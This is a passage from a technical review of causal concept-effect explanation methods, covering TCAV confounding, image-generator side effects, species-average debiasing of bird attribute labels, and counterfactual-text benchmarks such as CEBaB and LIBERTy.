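| Pasted object | 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% / 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
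| Blonde hair | 60% / 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 50% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Blonde hair | 99% / 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The networks used the concept once the correlation was strong enough, but the comparison without intervention always overstated how much. Estimates from two generated images stayed close to the true effect throughout. For bars and pasted objects, estimates from a real image and its generated twin were often about half the true effect or less, possibly because flaws in generation affect only one of the two images. On the coloured digits, where the true effect ranged from 0.058 to 0.094, both kinds of estimate came within 0.005 of it, while the comparison without intervention overstated it by more than half.

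The TCAV column is on a different scale, since TCAV counts signs and its neutral value is 0.5. Still, a score of 0.76 is misleading for a colour that the network ignores.

Two features of the experiment may make the generator look better than it is. No true effect was available for the faces, so the reference came from another generator, StarGAN, applied in the same way as the method that uses a real image and its twin. Those two columns match closely, but both generators could be making the same mistake. More importantly, the concept was always correlated with the class, and the autoencoder received the class label. In the problem that motivated the work, cars appear alongside bicycles, and the correlated concept may have no label.

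Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for such cases. The first treats the class itself as the concept, which should produce a large effect. On the digits, the average effect was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. The second adds a random dummy concept, which should have no effect, and the measured effect was 0.003. These checks can expose a generator that doesn't make the requested changes, but would probably miss one that adds a car whenever it adds a bicycle.

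*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* made a similar comparison on faces with StarGAN. For women whom a classifier had labelled "not attractive", arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995. When the generator added arched eyebrows to the young women in this group who lacked them, the label changed in only 3.4% of cases. Removing them from those who had them changed it in 8.5%. The paper suggests that correlated concepts may have inflated the TCAV score. The two measures also differ because a small step towards a concept can raise the classifier's score for everyone while changing few labels.

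### Why one image is safer than a whole class

Goyal and colleagues think confounding threatens global concept explanations more than most explanations of single images. For a single image, the pixels fully determine the output, and an analyst can change any pixel and run the network again. A global explanation summarises many images, in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. Changing a concept is also harder than changing a pixel, because it requires some way of generating a new image.

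They make an exception for pixel methods that fill in deleted regions with a model trained on data, because that model can introduce its own correlations. Shapley values can have the same problem. Suppose a model takes orientation and colour as inputs, outputs 1 for "vertical", and ignores colour. For a green vertical bar in the 90% dataset, the expected output is 0.5 with nothing known, 0.9 with only the colour known, and 1 once the orientation is known. Colour adds 0.4 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2, compared with 0.3 for orientation. If the missing orientation is instead drawn without regard to the colour, colour's Shapley value is zero.

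### Can one concept change alone?

The definition assumes that an intervention can set one concept while all the others keep their values. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this fails when concepts exclude each other. Nobody can be both bald and blonde, for example.

A subtler difficulty arises when one concept causes another, as smiling tends to open the mouth and age turns hair grey. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* therefore adds a causal graph of the concepts, so that an intervention on one also changes the concepts it causes. In its graph, makeup affects whether a face appears to have a pointed nose or arched eyebrows. For young women without makeup whom the classifier had labelled "not attractive", the probability that makeup would change the label was 0.41 when the nose and eyebrows could change too and 0.35 when they were held fixed. The first number measures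 makeup's total effect, and the second measures its effect apart from changes to the nose and eyebrows. Both are legitimate, so an explanation has to state which it reports.

The graph is another source of uncertainty. The researchers let a language model decide the direction of many of the arrows. One arrow runs from gender to smiling, which they concede is arguably not a true causal process and could even result from how the photographs were selected.

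### Does the generator bring the confounder along?

The other assumption is that the generator changes the concept without changing the things that usually accompany it. Goyal and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee this, and Nokhbeh Zaeem and Komeili object that the method needs either highly controllable data or very accurate generators. If the generator changes something else too, the estimate includes the effect of that change. Suppose a generator that repaints red bars green also turns one in five of them from horizontal to vertical. A classifier that uses only orientation would then seem to have a colour effect of 0.2.

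Most newer generators are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise step by step. Their images are far more realistic than those of a 2019 autoencoder, but the models still learn correlations. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) showed that editing a chest X-ray to remove a collapsed lung could also remove the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. *RadEdit* prevents this by using one mask for the region to edit and another for the region to keep. When the collapsed lung was removed but the drain was kept, a classifier still predicted a collapsed lung, which showed that it relied on the drain. Masks only work when the two features occupy different parts of the image, so they cannot separate a bar's colour from its orientation.

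Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, had the same problem with faces. In early experiments, changing whether a person smiled sometimes removed their hair or glasses. The researchers gave the generator four more labels as inputs (male, lipstick, bald and hat) and held them fixed during the edit, which again helps only with confounders that someone has labelled. They also note that increasing guidance, a setting that strengthens the generator's response to an instruction, makes the requested change more reliable but preserves less of the original person. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) found that ordinary guidance also amplifies attributes nobody asked to change, and reduced this by guiding the changed and unchanged attributes separately. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) instead adds a causal graph to an existing text-to-image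 model.

Image editors that follow written instructions still make changes that were not requested. According to *Scalable Minimal-Change Learning for Controllable Image Editing* (2026), the instruction "add glasses" subtly alters hair and skin, and changing a car's colour can redraw the background. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) studies edits that change a person's apparent demographic group when the prompt did not ask for this. Either side effect could change a classifier's output, and that change could be mistaken for the effect of the concept.

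*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) may have the most useful test for this purpose. Its benchmark has 316 pairs of descriptions that differ in a single attribute, and another 192 edits towards or away from stereotypical combinations. Edits away from the usual combination matter most for the causal concept effect. In the 90% dataset, nine out of ten colour changes turn a common kind of bar into a rare one, so the generator has to be most accurate for the bars with the fewest training examples.

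## Bird attributes and debiasing with the class label

Hidden context can also corrupt the concept labels that people supply. Suppose an annotator is asked whether a dark bird photographed above green water has a green back. The water changes the pixels and may also change her answer, so a model trained on many such answers can learn to predict a green back from green water. Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept Bottleneck Models with Instrumental Variables*, tried to remove this kind of error with a method from economics. The method needs only the class labels already in the classifier's training data, whereas the causal concept effect requires an image generator.

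Bahadori and Heckerman used CUB, the collection of 11,788 bird photographs from 200 species on which Koh and colleagues had trained their bottleneck model. Annotators had marked each of 312 attributes as present or absent and said how certain they were. The researchers turned these answers into a seven-step scale from 0 (definitely absent) to 1 (definitely present), with 0.5 for anything the annotator could not see. They then predicted each attribute in two ways, once with a network that saw the photograph and once with the average annotation for the species. They scored each prediction by how closely it ranked the test photographs in the same order as the annotations (Spearman correlation).

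For 112 of the 312 attributes, the photograph predicted the annotation better than the species did. (Koh and colleagues also used 112 attributes, but they chose theirs differently, by dropping the rare ones.) The largest gaps were all for back or upper-tail colours, such as a green back or a pink upper tail. Bahadori and Heckerman suggest that the gaps may come from noise in how attributes arise within a species, from hidden context that affects both the photograph and the annotation, or from both.

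Careless annotation mistakes unrelated to the picture can't explain the gap, because no network could predict them from it. Some of the gap may come from imprecise species averages, since each is computed from fewer than 30 training photographs. Any remaining gap must come from information about the annotations that is in the photographs but not in the species name. That could be misleading green water or a real difference between two birds of the same species.

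### Instrumental variables

Suppose an economist wants to know how much an extra year of schooling raises wages. Able people may stay in school longer and also earn more regardless of their schooling, so ability is a confounder, and it is hard to measure. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the textbook solution, which is to use the distance from people's homes to a school. Living nearby leads people to study longer but, by assumption, is unrelated to their ability and affects their wages only through schooling. Economists call such a variable an instrument.

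In an invented example, people who grew up near a college have 14 years of schooling on average and earn $24 an hour, while people who grew up far away have 12 years and earn $20. If ability is the same on average in both places, it can't account for the difference in wages. The two extra years of schooling come with an extra $4 an hour, so each year adds $2 an hour. Comparing individuals by their schooling might instead give $3 for each year, because that comparison includes the effect of ability.

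Two-stage least squares reaches the same answer with two regressions. *Differentially Private Two-Stage Gradient Descent for Instrumental Variable Regression* (2025) gives the general form. The first regression predicts schooling from the instrument, so the prediction is 14 for everyone near a college and 12 for everyone else. The second predicts wages from these values. Predicted schooling doesn't depend on individual ability, and the slope is (24 − 20) / (14 − 12) = 2.

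*Relative Bias Under Imperfect Identification in Observational Causal Inference* (2025) gives three conditions for an instrument. It must affect the cause under study, be independent of the confounder, and affect the outcome only through that cause. Economists call the last condition the exclusion restriction. *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?* (2023), which draws on more than 60 replicated studies, warns that independence and exclusion are different assumptions that each need their own justification. For example, able families moving to college towns would violate independence, and higher wages in those towns would violate exclusion.

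### The species as an instrument

Bahadori and Heckerman use the species as the instrument. The concept takes the place of schooling, the image takes the place of wages, and hidden context such as water or light takes the place of ability. Their causal graph corresponds to three equations:

d = f₁(y) + ε_d

c = d + h(u)

x = f₂(u, d) + f₃(y) + ε_x

Here y is the species, d the bird's true concept values, c the annotations, x the image and u the hidden context. The context affects the annotations through h and the image through f₂. The term f₃(y) covers everything about the species' appearance that the listed concepts leave out, so the concepts need not be complete. The two ε terms are noise. Bahadori and Heckerman assume that the context u and the noise ε_d are independent of the species.

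Substituting the first equation into the second gives c = f₁(y) + h(u) + ε_d. Now average the annotations over all photographs of one species:

E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u)] + E[ε_d]

Because u and ε_d don't depend on the species, the last two terms are the same for every species. Suppose green reflections add 0.5 to the "green back" annotation in one photograph out of five, regardless of species. A black species with a true value of 0.05 then averages 0.15, and a greenish species with a true value of 0.40 averages 0.50. Both averages are 0.10 too high, so subtracting the same constant corrects both.

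The argument needs only independence, not the exclusion restriction. The model violates that restriction because the term f₃(y) lets the species affect the image without going through the concepts. Averaging can therefore clean the concept labels, but unlike a valid instrument, it can't isolate the effect of the concepts on the image.

### The algorithm

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate E[c | y]. For the birds, this means averaging each attribute over the species' training photographs. Every photograph of a species then gets the same 312 averages in place of its own annotations.
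2. Train a network to predict these averages from the photograph. Because the predictions can be very uncertain, the network gives a probability distribution for the concept values instead of a single number for each.
3. Train the head g to predict the species from the concepts. For each photograph, draw 25 sets of concept values from the distribution in step 2, run g on each set, and fit the average output to the correct species.
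4. For each photograph, take the expected value of every concept and subtract that concept's average over all photographs. The results are the explanation, and sorting them ranks the concepts.

The subtraction in step 4 removes the constant left over from the averaging. It also makes a concept rank high when it is unusually strong in a photograph. But the ranking doesn't use g, so a concept that doesn't affect g's output can still rank first, and a crest whose absence helped to identify the species will rank near the bottom.

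Koh and colleagues had already done something close to step 1. They considered the annotations noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each class, so if more than half of the crows were annotated as having black wings, all crows were. Bahadori and Heckerman keep the graded averages and give a causal reason for using them. In a simple case with continuous concepts and a linear head, their method becomes one of Koh and colleagues' training schemes with averages in place of annotations.

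### TCAV and missing concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman suggest that the same averages can debias TCAV. The analyst replaces the concept labels with species averages before learning the concept vectors, and does not change the network being explained.

This could backfire when the concept and the class are correlated, as they were for the coloured bars. In the 90% dataset, averaging by class gives every vertical bar a "green" value of 0.9 and every horizontal bar 0.1, so the new label depends on orientation alone. A linear model trained to predict this label from the orientation and colour activations in the earlier calculation would put all its weight on orientation. The resulting vector is (1, 0) and the sensitivity is 1 for every image, so "green" again gets the highest possible TCAV score even though the network ignores colour. Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge that Goyal and colleagues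 address a different problem, correlations among concepts, and that the right method depends on which assumptions hold.

They also propose a way to measure how much the concepts leave out. After step 3, an unrestricted network learns to predict from the image the remaining error in the species prediction. If adding its output greatly improves accuracy, the concepts were incomplete. Because the concepts are fitted first, they get credit for any information that the image could also provide directly. A small remaining error therefore doesn't prove that the named attributes are enough, because the concept predictions may contain other clues to the species.

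### Simulated data

In simulated data, Bahadori and Heckerman knew the true concepts. They drew a label y and a confounder u, each a list of 100 random numbers, and mixed them with random matrices:

d = W₁y + noise

c = d + W₂u

x = W₃d + W₄u + noise

They then compared the estimated concepts with the true values W₁y. The ordinary two-step procedure stayed biased however much data they used, because more data only makes its estimate of c more precise, and c includes the confounder. The debiased estimates were closer to the true values, but with enough data they were perfect only when the label and the confounder acted in separate directions. The researchers created this case by letting the label affect 50 dimensions and the confounder the other 50. Without this separation, the 100 numbers in x mix 100 concept values with 100 confounder values, and no function of x can fully separate them.

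The simulation supports the derivation, but it was built to satisfy the derivation's assumptions. The label and the confounder were independent, and the equation for x includes no direct effect of the label, so the exclusion assumption also holds. Either assumption could fail for real photographs.

### Results on the birds

On the bird photographs, debiasing raised the average correlation between the concepts predicted from the image and the species averages from 0.406 to 0.508, and from 0.283 to 0.389 for the colour attributes with the largest gaps. But the debiased model was trained to predict the species averages, so it would predict them better than a model trained on individual annotations even if there were no confounding.

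The share of test photographs with the correct species among the model's top five guesses rose from 39.5% to 49.3%. Prediction improved, but the explanations may not have, because averages differ between species and a network trained to predict them learns to tell species apart. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, saw the same effect with majority votes. Their bottleneck model identified 58.2% of the birds when trained on individual annotations and 72.6% when trained on species-level labels for the same attributes. Accuracy in Bahadori and Heckerman's experiment remained low even with the improvement. Koh and colleagues' best bottleneck model, which used a different network and fewer attributes, got about 80% of species right on its first guess.

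The third result comes from a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR. If an analyst deletes some inputs and accuracy falls, the model may have needed them, or it may perform poorly because the reduced inputs are unlike its training data. Retraining the model on the reduced inputs rules out the second possibility. Bahadori and Heckerman set the lowest-ranked 10% to 95% of concepts to zero, retrained the head, and measured accuracy again. They ran the test three times and divided each method's accuracy by its accuracy with nothing removed.

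The debiased model kept a larger share of its accuracy throughout, so its ranking was better at finding concepts the head did not need. Both models improved slightly when they lost a few concepts, and both remained fairly accurate with only 5% left, or about 16 of the 312. However, the researchers retrained only the head, so the remaining concept values could still contain clues from anywhere in the photograph. The ranking also differs between photographs, so which 16 concepts remain can itself help to identify the species.

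Individual photographs are easier to judge. One shows a pelagic cormorant in coloured light with reflections. The annotator marked its back and upper tail as definitely green, but the debiased model's predictions did not match those labels.

| Bird and attribute | Annotation | Species average | Debiased prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelagic cormorant, green back | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Pelagic cormorant, green upper tail | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
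| Ivory gull, green back | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The correction is convincing for the cormorant, because a species average of 0.12 suggests that few annotators saw green on other birds of this species. Debiasing can also improve the concept rankings. For one duck, the ordinary model's top concepts were mostly belly and underpart colours, including grey, pink and green, while the debiased list began with a duck-like shape and a spatulate bill.

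The gull is different because its annotation of 0.5 means "not visible". Bahadori and Heckerman count this annotation as a failure, but if the annotator couldn't see the gull's back, it was correct for this photograph. The prediction of 0.08 is a good guess about ivory gulls in general.

### When the background goes with the species

The derivation assumes that hidden context is equally common for every species. If seabirds usually appear above water and crows usually don't, the average becomes

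E[c | y] = f₁(y) + E[h(u) | y] + E[ε_d]

and the middle term now differs between species. Return to the reflections that add 0.5 to the "green back" annotation, and suppose they occur in four out of five cormorant photographs but never with crows. Both birds have a true value of 0.05. The crow's average is correct, but the cormorant's is 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.45. Subtracting a constant can't fix both. Training on these averages would even spread the error, because a cormorant photographed on dry rock would get the same 0.45.

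The comparison that motivated the method would also miss this problem. When the background depends on the species, the species average predicts the misleading annotations well, so the attribute is less likely to be among the 112 that the photograph predicts better. A more direct check would be to label the backgrounds and compare annotations of the same species in photographs with and without water.

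### This bird or its species

Averaging also removes real differences within a species. In the equations, any difference between a bird and the rest of its species is part of ε_d, which the method treats as noise. Suppose half the photographs of a species show red males and half show brown females. The average for "red" is then 0.5 for both sexes, which is also the value used when the annotator couldn't see the color.

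*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) found a case of this with majority voting. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. The model predicted black underparts for those birds too, and its correct species prediction depended on this error. A user who corrects the concept to white, to match the photograph, can therefore cause the model to name the wrong species.

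Such disagreements are common. Saralajew and colleagues found that the majority-voted labels matched the individual annotations for about 82% of image-attribute pairs. Agreement was still only about 84% among annotations marked "definitely", so uncertain annotators weren't the main cause. The disagreements came from parts of the bird that the photograph doesn't show, differences between birds of one species, and mistakes by annotators. Majority voting corrects only the mistakes. It also labels hidden parts with what is typical of the species and replaces correct annotations of unusual birds with the typical value.

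The equations also show when averaging helps with an individual bird. The annotation differs from the bird's true value d by h(u), and the species value f₁(y) differs from it by ε_d. With the constants removed, the species value is closer on average if birds within the species vary less than context distorts the annotations. That is plausible for green backs in cormorants and implausible for plumage that differs between the sexes. The annotations alone can't show which effect is larger, because they reveal only the sum h(u) + ε_d. A second set of annotations made with the background removed would help to separate the two terms. If the dataset recorded each bird's sex, averaging by species and sex would preserve the difference between the sexes.

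A further problem lies in step 2. The network's target depends only on the species, so the best prediction it can make from an image, measured by squared error, is

Σ P(y | x) · E[c | y]

where the sum runs over the species. An ordinary species classifier with a table of species averages could compute this. For the cormorant, suppose the classifier is 90% sure of the pelagic cormorant, whose average for "green back" is 0.12, and gives the other 10% to a species whose average is 0.02. The result is 0.9 × 0.12 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.11, the same value as the debiased prediction, and the classifier might have recognised the bird by its head. Saralajew and colleagues make the same point about majority-voted labels, and in their tests models trained on such labels used the head to predict attributes of the body, wings and tail.

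So the debiased values describe a typical member of the species the model predicts. The head still receives these values, so in that sense they describe the model correctly. But they are weak evidence that the model found a dark back in this photograph and used it to recognise a cormorant, because it may have recognised the cormorant first.

### Later causal bottleneck models

Later work has mostly addressed related problems. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) deals with wrong labels by changing the training loss. When the researchers flipped 40% of the concept labels at random, simple bottleneck models trained with the new loss could outperform more complex ones trained in the usual way. The method keeps a separate label for every image, so birds of the same species can have different labels. But green reflections shift many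 labels in the same direction rather than at random, and a network can learn that pattern from the image.

*MCCE* (2024) estimates causal concept effects when some concepts are unobserved, and tries to account for the resulting bias in the estimates for the observed concepts.

Other methods model how the concepts affect each other. Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *DiConStruct*, train a second model to explain an existing one with a causal graph of concepts, in which smoking, for example, affects both cholesterol and weight. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that the second model's outputs may not match the original's, and instead build the graph into the bottleneck model. Ordinary bottleneck models treat every concept as a direct cause of the class, even one that may only accompany the class, as swelling accompanies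 arthritis. In the new model, each concept is a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that depend on the input, and correcting one concept also updates the concepts it affects.

De Felice and colleagues find the graph by running a search algorithm on the data, which leaves the direction of some links open. They then query a language model ten times about each of these links, giving it access to relevant documents, and use the majority answer. The graph addresses confounding between concepts but takes the concept labels as given. When no human labels exist, CLIP generates them from the whole image, so green water could affect the label much as it affects a human annotator.

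Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, instead train the model so that the concepts it reports are the ones that drive its output. Their example is a bird classifier that reports red plumage for every cardinal while relying on the crest. Each concept is a list of numbers whose length shows whether the concept is present and whose direction shows how it looks in this image. Besides the usual losses for the class and the concepts, training penalises violations of three conditions:

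- **Necessity:** making an absent concept present should not change the output.
- **Sufficiency:** starting with every concept at zero, the separate effects of switching on each present concept should add up to the correct output.
- **Independence:** the separate effects of all concepts should add up to the effect of switching them on together.

An optional fourth penalty requires each present concept to carry at least an equal share of the total effect, so that a few concepts can't account for all of it. A concept can then have an effect because training required it to, whether or not it is informative about the class. The necessity condition may also have a drawback, since a head that has learned not to respond when absent concepts are switched on might also fail to respond when a user adds a concept that the model missed.

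Rountree and colleagues state that they measure the effects of concepts on the output inside the model, and they assume the concept labels are accurate enough. If annotators marked cormorants as green because of the water, this training could make "green back" a real cause of the prediction even though the concept still responded to water.

An expert who notices such a concept can remove it. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra convert that removal into extra labels for the training images, then retrain the model on them so that it relies less on the unwanted concept. This method repairs the model, unlike the similarly named ROAR test. It depends on the expert noticing the problem, which is harder when the concept is listed as "green back" but the model is responding to the water.

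## Concept effects checked against counterfactual texts

A concept such as good service is harder to locate in a text than the green water is in a photograph. It may lie in one adjective, in an anecdote about a waiter, or in what the reviewer leaves out, so deleting words doesn't cleanly remove it. Measuring its effect requires a second text, the one that the same person would have written if the service had been different.

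Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, define the individual causal concept effect as the difference between a model's outputs for the two texts:

ICaCE(x, c → c′) = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is the original text, in which the concept has the value c. The counterfactual x′ is the text that results from setting the concept to c′ while keeping the circumstances behind the original the same. The model outputs a probability for each class, so the effect has one number per class. Averaging the effect over many texts gives the causal concept effect that Goyal and colleagues measured on images.

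Suppose a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains of a rude waiter, and a classifier gives it a 70% chance of four stars and a 20% chance of five. If the waiter had been friendly, the classifier would have given the review a 20% chance of four stars and a 70% chance of five. The effect of changing the service from rude to friendly is then −0.5 for four stars and +0.5 for five. But the customer wrote only one review of that meal, so someone has to supply the review the customer would have written if the waiter had been friendly.

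### Restaurant reviews with human-written edits

Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 OpenTable reviews and asked crowdworkers to write counterfactual versions by changing one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) to positive, negative or unmentioned, and leaving the rest alone. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five crowdworkers then labelled the concepts in each text and rated it from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, a majority agreed that the concept had the intended value.

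Changing a text's description of the food from negative to positive raised the crowdworkers' ratings by 1.84 stars on average, and raised the ratings predicted by a classifier built on BERT, an early language model, by 1.90. For service, the increases were 0.98 and 1.42. Service affected the classifier's ratings more than people's, so a faithful explanation of the classifier should give 1.42 as the effect of service.

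An explanation method has to estimate these effects without access to the edited text. Abraham and colleagues tested six methods against a simple baseline called matching. To estimate the effect of a friendly waiter in the lobster review, matching finds another customer's review with good food, good decor, good service and no mention of noise, then takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two reviews. Matching beat almost all the other methods, including TCAV, and only two equalled it on any of three measures of error. One, INLP, removes the directions in the activations that a linear classifier can use to predict the concept, then compares the outputs before and after. The other, S-Learner, fits a simple model that predicts the classifier's output from the concept labels.

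The baseline had more information than some of the other methods. It used predicted labels for all four concepts and the new value of the concept being changed. TCAV used neither, so its estimate was the same whether the service went from bad to good or from good to unmentioned.

### Learning from the edits, or generating new ones

*Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu et al., 2022) uses such edits as training data. The method trains a copy of the classifier to match the original's output on ordinary reviews. The copy also learns to predict the original's output on an edited review from only the unedited review and a signal for the change. In one version, the signal is an extra token added to the text. In the other, each concept has its own block of activations, and the researchers signal a change by overwriting that block. For example, to signal good service, they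 overwrite the "service" block with values computed from another review in which the service was good.

For the BERT classifier, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, measured as the distance between the estimated and reference effects. Both versions of the copy reduced it to 0.45. When the training pairs came from matching instead of human edits, the version with the extra token had an error of 0.63, still below 0.74. The copies predicted ratings about as well as the originals, so Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the copy itself. Explaining the original models instead requires training a separate copy for each one.

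A language model can also write the counterfactual when someone asks for an explanation. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted ChatGPT to change one concept and hold its confounders fixed, but not its mediators (the concepts it affects). On CEBaB, the average error was 0.30 to 0.32 for the prompted counterfactuals, 0.28 for a small model fine-tuned on human edits, 0.52 for the best matching method (one match per review), and 0.66 for a random match.

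Gat and colleagues also proved that explanations from approximate counterfactuals rank concepts in the order of their true effects, a property they call order-faithfulness. A method that uses only observed data can get the order wrong when there is a hidden confounder. But the proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals give the right output on average, and researchers using CEBaB can only check this assumption against the texts human editors wrote.

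### Texts from a written-out causal model

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replace the human editor with a causal model in which every equation is known. They built three datasets. In one, a model grades job applicants from a CV-style personal statement. In another, it reads a medical forum post and decides between migraine, sinusitis and influenza. In the third, it reads an interview between a nurse and a personnel officer and predicts whether the nurse will experience no violence at work, verbal violence or physical violence. The texts average 310 to 350 words, and each one arises in three steps:

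1. Draw the concept values in causal order. Each value depends on the concept's causes and some random noise.
2. Draw a template, which gives the text its structure, and a persona, which supplies incidental details such as a hobby or a family anecdote.
3. Have GPT-4o write the text from the concept values, the template and the persona, with random sampling switched off.

To make a counterfactual, the researchers keep the noise, template and persona, set one concept to a new value, and recompute every concept downstream of it. GPT-4o then writes the text again. With random sampling on, the second text might tell a completely different story. The test sets contain 3,247 pairs of original and counterfactual texts.

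In the causal model for CVs, race, gender and age influence education, and education influences almost everything else. The table shows an applicant aged 33 to 44 whose education changes from high school to a master's degree. The equations come from LIBERTy, but the noise values (the last number in each sum) are invented. Each concept is coded as a whole number starting at 0, so age (A) is 1 for this applicant and education (E) goes from 0 to 2. The model rounds each sum to the nearest allowed value.

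| Concept | Sum | Original | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work experience (W) | 0.5A + 0.3E − 0.1 | 0.4: 2–5 years | 1.0: 6–10 years |
| Socioeconomic status (S) | 0.45E + 0.25A + 0.2 | 0.45: low | 1.35: medium |
| Volunteering (V) | 0.2E + 0.3S − 0.1 | −0.1: no | 0.6: yes |
| Certificates (C) | 0.15(E + W) + 0.1 | 0.1: no | 0.55: yes |
| Quality | 0.3(E + V + C + W) + 0.1 | 0.1: not recommended | 1.6: recommended |

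The second statement therefore describes someone with a master's degree, more experience, a higher status, voluntary work and certificates. The explained model processes both statements, and the difference between its outputs is the reference effect of education. The quality row is the simulation's grade, which is the label for training models on this data. If education alone had changed, the last sum would have been 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the applicant would have become only a "potential hire".

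Changing one concept in a text sometimes changes others. In one of LIBERTy's printed examples, changing a nurse from male to female also moves the nurse from a psychiatric department to intensive care. In another, an applicant's socioeconomic status rises from low to medium and nothing else changes.

### Scoring the estimates

Toker and colleagues score each method on error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance is the average of three distances between the estimated and reference effects: one for direction, one for size and one for both together. A perfect estimate scores zero. Order-faithfulness is a score based on Gat and colleagues' condition. For two concept changes to the same text, it is the number of classes for which the estimated difference between their effects has the same sign as the reference difference.

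Suppose the true effects on the three grades are (−0.5, 0.1, 0.4) for education and (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05) for certificates. The difference is (−0.3, −0.05, 0.35). A method that estimates the effects as (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and (−0.1, 0.05, 0.05) gets a difference of (−0.2, 0.15, 0.05). Two of the three signs agree, so the score is 0.67. Guessing the signs at random would give about 0.5. This measure suits methods whose outputs are on an arbitrary scale.

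The tests applied the explanation methods to five models. Three (DeBERTa-v3, T5 and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5) were fine-tuned on LIBERTy's data, while Llama-3.1 8B and GPT-4o received only instructions. All five are old by late 2026, so the results are better evidence about the explanation methods than about current models. The matching methods averaged over three matches per text, and Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote the generated counterfactuals.

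| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, encoder without fine-tuning | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Linear erasure (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

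The best-scoring method fine-tunes a DeBERTa encoder to predict the class, then looks for texts with similar activations in which the concept has the new value. Its lead depends heavily on the model it explains. For the DeBERTa classifier, which is nearly the same network as the method's own encoder, it scored 0.16 and 0.88. For GPT-4o it scored 0.48 and 0.70, only slightly better than matching on concept probabilities, which scored 0.52 and 0.68.

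The erasure result isn't directly comparable with the others. LEACE removes linear information about a concept from the activations, so it can represent an absent symptom but not a change from one race to another. The researchers therefore ran it only on the medical posts and the three fine-tuned models. In that setting, generated counterfactuals averaged 0.59 and 0.47, only slightly better than erasure.

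Toker and colleagues also compared rankings of concepts over a whole dataset. ConceptSHAP, which assigns Shapley values to concepts, used TCAV's vectors and ordered 33% to 45% of concept pairs correctly, depending on the dataset, whereas random ordering would get 50% right. Matching with the fine-tuned encoder ordered 78% to 88% correctly, although these averages also include the two models for which ConceptSHAP was not run.

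### Why generated counterfactuals led on one benchmark and lost on the other

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. A CEBaB editor makes a small change to a short review, and a language model asked for the same change edits the review similarly. A good score on CEBaB may therefore show that the language model edits like a person. In LIBERTy, the right answer depends on the causal model. Gemini had no data from the causal model, so it had no basis for pairing a master's degree with voluntary work. The matching methods search texts that the causal model produced, in which such concepts occur together.

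This explanation is plausible for the CVs but doesn't fit the medical posts. In these posts, the disease causes the symptoms, and the only symptoms with downstream effects are sensitivity to light and nasal congestion, which influence headache. So a simple edit should come close to the right counterfactual, yet generated counterfactuals did worst on these posts (0.67 and 0.36). Differences in wording may be part of the reason, since Gemini edited the texts and GPT-4o wrote the references. Ties may also have lowered the order score, which was only 0.10 for Llama-3.1, far below chance. This could happen if many edits left the model's output unchanged and a difference of zero matched neither sign.

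The choice of prompt made less difference. In a comparison on the CVs, the prompt that named both confounders and mediators scored 0.57 and 0.54. Toker and colleagues call it the best of four and used it throughout, but another prompt, "Fix All", scored slightly better in their own comparison, at 0.54 and 0.58. Neither prompt scored close to the best matching method. The one exception to the general result was GPT-4o on CVs, where generated counterfactuals had the lowest error of any method (0.43).

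The winning matching method had also done badly earlier, on CEBaB's restaurant reviews. Gat and colleagues tried an encoder fine-tuned to predict the star rating, and with one match per review it did no better than choosing a match at random (0.66 for both). An encoder trained on ratings may prefer matches with the same rating, which would hide the effect of better service. Toker and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning finds more meaningful neighbours, but that doesn't explain why the method failed on CEBaB. Because the two benchmarks disagree this much, a method's rank on either is weak evidence of how well it would do on a third kind of text.

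### Race, gender and age

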